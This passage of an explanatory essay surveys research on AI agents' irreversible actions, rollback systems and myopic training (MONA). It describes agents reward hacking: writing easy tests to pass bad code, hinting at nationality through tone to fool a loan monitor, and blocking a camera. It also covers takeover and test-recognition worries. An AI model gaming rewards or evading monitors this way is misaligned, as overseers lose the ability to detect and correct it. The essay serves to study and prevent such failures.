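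Once an agent has taken a compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, planning can't remove the loss, so Zhai and colleagues try to save the rest of the work. Under their rule, the agent finds the earliest such action, undoes what it can from that point on, and plans again. The conference agent would keep its venue search and list of talks, and start again from the deposit. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this did about as well as starting the whole task over and wasted about a fifteenth as many steps. But the rule can undo too much. If the agent had booked a caterer after the hall, it would cancel the caterer even if the caterer was free on both dates.

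In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) grade agents' tools from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, for the least recoverable. An action counts as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A public message that the agent deletes an hour later fails the last condition.

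Of the 536 tools the researchers graded, 333 can only read. Of the other 203, 31 were exactly reversible and 115 were graded R4. These grades are drafts made with AI help, and the counts are not weighted by how often agents use each tool. The drafts may also be too optimistic. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving grades that an AI proposed, 67 of 148 tools were rated less recoverable than in the draft and 6 were rated more recoverable.

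Their experiments also showed that later changes can make an action harder to reverse, as with the traffic engineer's one-way streets. If a colleague edits a file after the agent does, restoring the agent's saved copy erases the colleague's work. A merging program could keep both sets of changes when they were in different paragraphs, but someone had to resolve changes that overlapped.

One precaution is to stop an agent from taking any step it cannot undo. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a program that does roughly this. Before each action that would change something, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. They tried it with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average reward for completing tasks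 rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, one weak model improved from 0.29 to 0.47, while the strongest fell from 0.66 to 0.54. A likely reason is that customers often want things that are hard to undo, and a capable agent usually gets them right. Some of the lost reward may still be worth accepting, since the reward does not measure how much harm the program prevented.

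The usual alternative to blocking an action is to ask a person for permission. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack and found that their gate would have triggered about 1.6 permission requests per run. People who repeatedly approve harmless requests may stop reading the requests.

### Rewinding after a mistake

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) documents a test in which an agent made an error it could not repair. The agent had to fix faults in Astropy, a software library for astronomy, and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately corrupt, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It fixed the library correctly but ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which replaced the six corrupt files with valid ones. The agent later made new corrupt files, which the library rejected as it should, but their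 contents did not match the originals. The agent met nine of the ten requirements and failed the task.

Zhuang and colleagues built a system that saves the agent's record and its working files before each decision. An agent that gets stuck can pick an earlier point, restore both, and carry forward a note on what went wrong. On the Astropy task, an agent with this system made the same mistake, went back to just before it, kept its repairs to the library, and met all ten requirements.

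They then tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and removed one part at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Restores the files and the record, and keeps a note | 87.8% |
| Restores the files, but not the record | 65.9% |
| Restores the files and the record, but keeps no note | 51.2% |
| Restores the record, but not the files | 43.9% |

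Restoring the agent's beliefs without restoring the world was worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent then planned around files that had since been changed or deleted. Losing the note was nearly as bad. The researchers designed these tasks around operations that destroy information, which favors a system built to recover it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

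An agent may also fail to notice that it is stuck. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a separate reviewer check the agent's progress, more often when the agent seems to be doing badly. If the agent is getting nowhere, the system returns to the latest saved state from which it could avoid the problem. Over three sets of tasks, the average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the best competing method's, depending on the language model. Neither rollback nor written reflection helped much alone. On simulated science experiments, one model succeeded 67.9% of the time as an ordinary agent, 69.4% with rollback only, 70.5% with written reflection only, and 76.8% with both.

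All of this works inside a sandbox. AgentRewind restores a folder of files but cannot undo a network request or anything else outside that folder. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving that information and 27 offered any kind of rollback. The survey describes rollback of external effects, such as payments, as "rarer still". It covers mostly published research, so companies may have recovery tools that it missed. Better software can solve only part of the problem, because getting a payment back, unlike restoring a file from a saved copy, takes the cooperation of whoever received it.

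### Leaving the long view to an overseer

Lindblom thought officials could neglect important consequences if other people attended to them. A team at Google DeepMind has built a similar division of labour into the training of AI agents.

In reinforcement learning, *reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that the designers would not want. An agent that values later rewards has a reason to use its early steps to set up a hack, and the overseer may not recognise those steps for what they are. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that reason by training the agent to choose each action a, in situation s, to maximise

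r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training would replace r_A with the sum of the agent's later rewards. Under MONA the agent has a valuation horizon of one step, however far ahead it can predict. It may be able to predict that a hack would work three steps later, but training gives it no incentive to act on that prediction.

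The approval plays the same role as the terminal value that the fishery manager put on fish left in the water. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent learns the best possible policy if the approval equals the true future value under that policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future value with that expert in charge. The agent's performance therefore depends a good deal on the overseer's judgment.

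They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- *Writing tests and code.* A language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns a reward for passing those tests. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough.
- *Judging loans.* A language model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the right answer, and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time.
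- *Pushing blocks.* In a simple grid world, an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a block go in, so an agent that blocks the camera's view can score twice.

Both methods used the same rewards in the first two settings. Ordinary training produced reward hacking in all three. The programming agent wrote easy tests and then bad code that passed them. The loan agent never named a nationality, but it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that difference in wording to make its decision. MONA's agents learned none of these tricks. Its programming agent earned less reward in training but did better on thorough tests the researchers had held back.

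An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the grader gives 0.1 to both easy tests and thorough tests. The code then earns 1 for passing all the easy tests, or 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.1 and 0.7, and pushes the agent towards easy tests. When MONA trains the first step, it compares only the grader's scores, which are equal, so it doesn't push the agent either way.

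MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and any agent can learn to flatter its overseer. An agent trained with MONA also cannot learn a brilliant strategy that the overseer would mistake for a blunder, as experts at first mistook a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. Farquhar and colleagues meant the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose reward hacking people could mostly still detect and fix.

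### How approval differs from mutual adjustment

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that an overseer should approve a step because it looks sensible in advance, and should not wait to see how it turns out. They tested approval based on results, which might seem more reliable than guessing, on the loan task. A fixed copy of the model finished each case, and the outcome served as the approval. The agent went back to hinting at nationality through its tone, because the copy picked up the hints.

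This is nearly the reverse of partisan mutual adjustment, in which Lindblom's church leaders could respond after the highway had driven away their congregations. MONA's overseer has to foresee the harm, because no affected group can object later in training if the overseer misses it.

The difference is justified because an agent trained on observed results learns to produce whatever makes the results look good, whereas highway planners are not trying to make an empty church look full. But the restriction has a serious drawback, because adaptive managers learn by comparing predictions with results. Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to consult more people, for example through a prediction market, where traders bet on how well a step will turn out. This adds points of view, but they warn that traders in the loan task might spot the hidden hint, correctly predict a high reward, and bet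 on it without telling anyone that the step was a cheat. Traders lack the reason Lindblom's partisans have to complain, which is that the harm falls on them.

MONA's results might suggest that a shorter horizon is always safer, but its designers give a counterexample to any simple rule of this kind. In their example, an agent that counts one step ends with a total reward of 91, and an agent that counts two steps ends with −91. Rewards like these, which are invented, would do it:

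| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 90 | 91 |
| B | 0 | 9 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts only the first step prefers A. Counting two steps favors B, by 9 to 1, and counting all three favors A again, so the one-step agent chose well only by luck. A short-sighted agent could also be unlucky, since the first move of a long reward hack might earn a high reward by itself. The agent could then make that move by accident and exploit it afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that MONA rules this out, though they consider it much less dangerous than an agent that searches for hacks on purpose.

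In the grid world, a longer horizon made hacking more common. But when the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task reliably. Some intermediate horizons still gave good results without hacking, though a designer with an unreliable overseer may have to accept some risk of it.

### When a short horizon makes an agent reckless

MONA relies on someone else's judgement to account for consequences beyond the agent's short valuation horizon. If nothing accounts for them, an agent running out of resources may start to gamble. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model in which each result raises or lowers an agent's budget, and the agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero.

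In their example, an AI assistant talks to an impatient user. The budget is the user's 10 points of patience, and the assistant is optimized only for its next answer. If an answer uses up more than 10 points, the user leaves, and the assistant doesn't bear the loss beyond those 10.

| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always +1 | 1 | 1 |
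| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant chooses the very detailed one, because to the assistant a loss of 100 is no worse than a loss of 10. The owner of a nearly bankrupt company has the same incentive to gamble when creditors will bear most of the loss.

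Making a safe action more attractive works. Asking for more detail can't end in disaster, and the assistant would choose it if it scored more than the 9 points the assistant expects from the detailed answer. A heavier penalty for disaster doesn't work. If the penalty for the worst result rose from 100 points to 1,000, the true average of the detailed answer would fall to −40.5, but the assistant would still count it as 9.

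A bigger budget also makes the assistant more cautious. With more than 50 points of patience left, it would choose the moderate answer even on its last turn, because it would bear enough of the possible loss itself. A longer horizon can make an agent with little budget left cautious, since losing the user means losing all later rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated that the agent would give up the risky choice at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds, far longer than the two or three steps that worked best in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. A designer who shortens the horizon to limit model error may therefore encourage risky choices if the agent can run out of a resource and somebody else bears the damage.

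The proof covers perfectly rational agents that know the odds, and real language models may behave differently. It also implies that if a task has a fixed end, a long horizon only postpones the problem, because every agent eventually reaches its last few rounds.

### Five agents sharing a lake

A fixed end also matters when several agents draw on the same stock. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a lake, a pasture, or the right to pollute. In the fishing version, five agents each decide every month how much to catch, and the remaining fish then breed. If the agents take too much, the stock collapses permanently. The paper points out that even a purely selfish agent has to hold back to get the largest catch in the long run.

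How much an agent should hold back depends on when the game ends. Suppose five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double by the next month. The agents can then take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they know the game ends after the twelfth month, their best joint plan is to do this for eleven months and catch all 100 tonnes in the twelfth, because fish left in the lake at the end are worth nothing to them.

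For an agent that cares only about its own catch, a known end removes the reason for restraint much earlier. Every agent will take all it can in the twelfth month. If an agent leaves a tonne in the lake in the eleventh, that tonne will double, but the agent can expect to catch only a fifth of the result, or 0.4 tonnes, so it does better to take the tonne now. The same reasoning applies to the tenth month, and so on back to the first. If nobody knows when the game will end, restraint can be worthwhile, because an agent that overfishes this month may lose the others' cooperation for a long time. Researchers who want to know whether agents care about the future should therefore hide the end date or give the agents credit for the fish they leave.

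In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim for up to 12 rounds with five copies of one language model that could not communicate with each other. The table shows how much of the 12 rounds the shared resource lasted on average under each of three ways of reasoning.

| Way of reasoning | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
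| Predict the other agents, then respond | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

Plain step-by-step agents exhausted the lake in fewer than six rounds on average. Predicting the other agents' actions did not reliably help, since an agent that expects everyone else to fish has a reason to fish first. Theory of Scene, the researchers' own method, instructs each agent to work out whether they must divide the resource, and then to take the share matching its label. When Yuan and colleagues removed the part about roles, average survival across the three versions fell from 85% to 58%, because the agents divided the entire stock instead of only the amount it could replenish.

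*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that agents may fail to cooperate because they cannot predict the long-term effects of their actions. Yuan and colleagues' results point at least partly to a different cause, because their instructions mainly concerned how to share, not how far ahead to look. The marsh owners had the same difficulty, since each could foresee the flooding and still gain by draining.

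Copies of one model have an advantage over the marsh owners because they tend to reason alike and can settle on the same method of dividing the catch without discussing it. Agents from different developers may settle on different methods.

### Errors that nobody notices

Rewinding and oversight depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. In Zhuang and colleagues' engineering tasks, a checking program reported the first requirement the agent had failed after each attempt, but few real tasks come with such a program.

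*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a 2022 essay by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that if AI causes a catastrophe, it will probably be in a situation where trial and error breaks down. If people can see what is wrong with an AI system, they can usually keep trying fixes until one works. But AI could improve so quickly that nobody gets a second try, or the problem could stay hidden. Training on human ratings can make hidden problems more likely, since it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. People may also not know what to ask. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether the design makes it easier to build a bomb.

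The loan experiment shows the same problem on a small scale. The monitor recorded almost no violations while nationality was driving the decisions. Frequent revision would not have helped a bank that relied on that monitor, just as it would not have helped the Prussian foresters.

Joe Rogero's 2025 essay sequence, *Against Muddling Through*, applies this worry to AI companies that plan to deal with problems as they come up. Rogero argues that the companies lack the tools to correct their course in time, and that they cannot count on AI to solve the problem for them because a system capable enough to do so would already be capable enough to rebel. Lindblom's defence of muddling through does not answer this argument, because he assumed that injured groups would notice their injuries and survive to complain about them.

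Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the best reply in 2022, in response to similar arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano agreed that developers may get only one chance with the first system able to take over, but argued that they can still learn from earlier experiments. Researchers can deliberately create a hidden failure in a weak system, where they know the right answer, and see which methods expose it. Farquhar and colleagues did this with the loan agent. When they changed only the nationality on each application, the agent's performance collapsed, which revealed what the monitor had missed. Developers can then improve their detection methods by trial and error, even if they cannot safely use trial and error with the most dangerous systems.

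The reply is strongest for failures that someone has already imagined. Changing the nationality on a form shows whether an agent relies on nationality, but not whether it relies on age. A more capable system might also behave well in tests because it recognises them. More checks help only if they differ. If each of five independent checks has an even chance of catching a flaw, all five will miss it about 3% of the time, but five checks with the same blind spot will miss it half the time, as often as a single check would.
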